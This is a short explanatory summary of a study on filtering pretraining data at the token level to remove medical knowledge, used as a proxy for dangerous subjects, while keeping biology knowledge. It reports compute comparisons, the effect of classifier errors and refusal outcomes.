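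Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their method filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. One version left the medical tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a placeholder.

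A model trained on unfiltered text needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the tokens replaced. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. Classifier mistakes made filtering less effective, but lowering the threshold made up for much of this, though it also removed more harmless text. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so the advantage of keeping toxic text doesn't extend to every kind of unwanted material.
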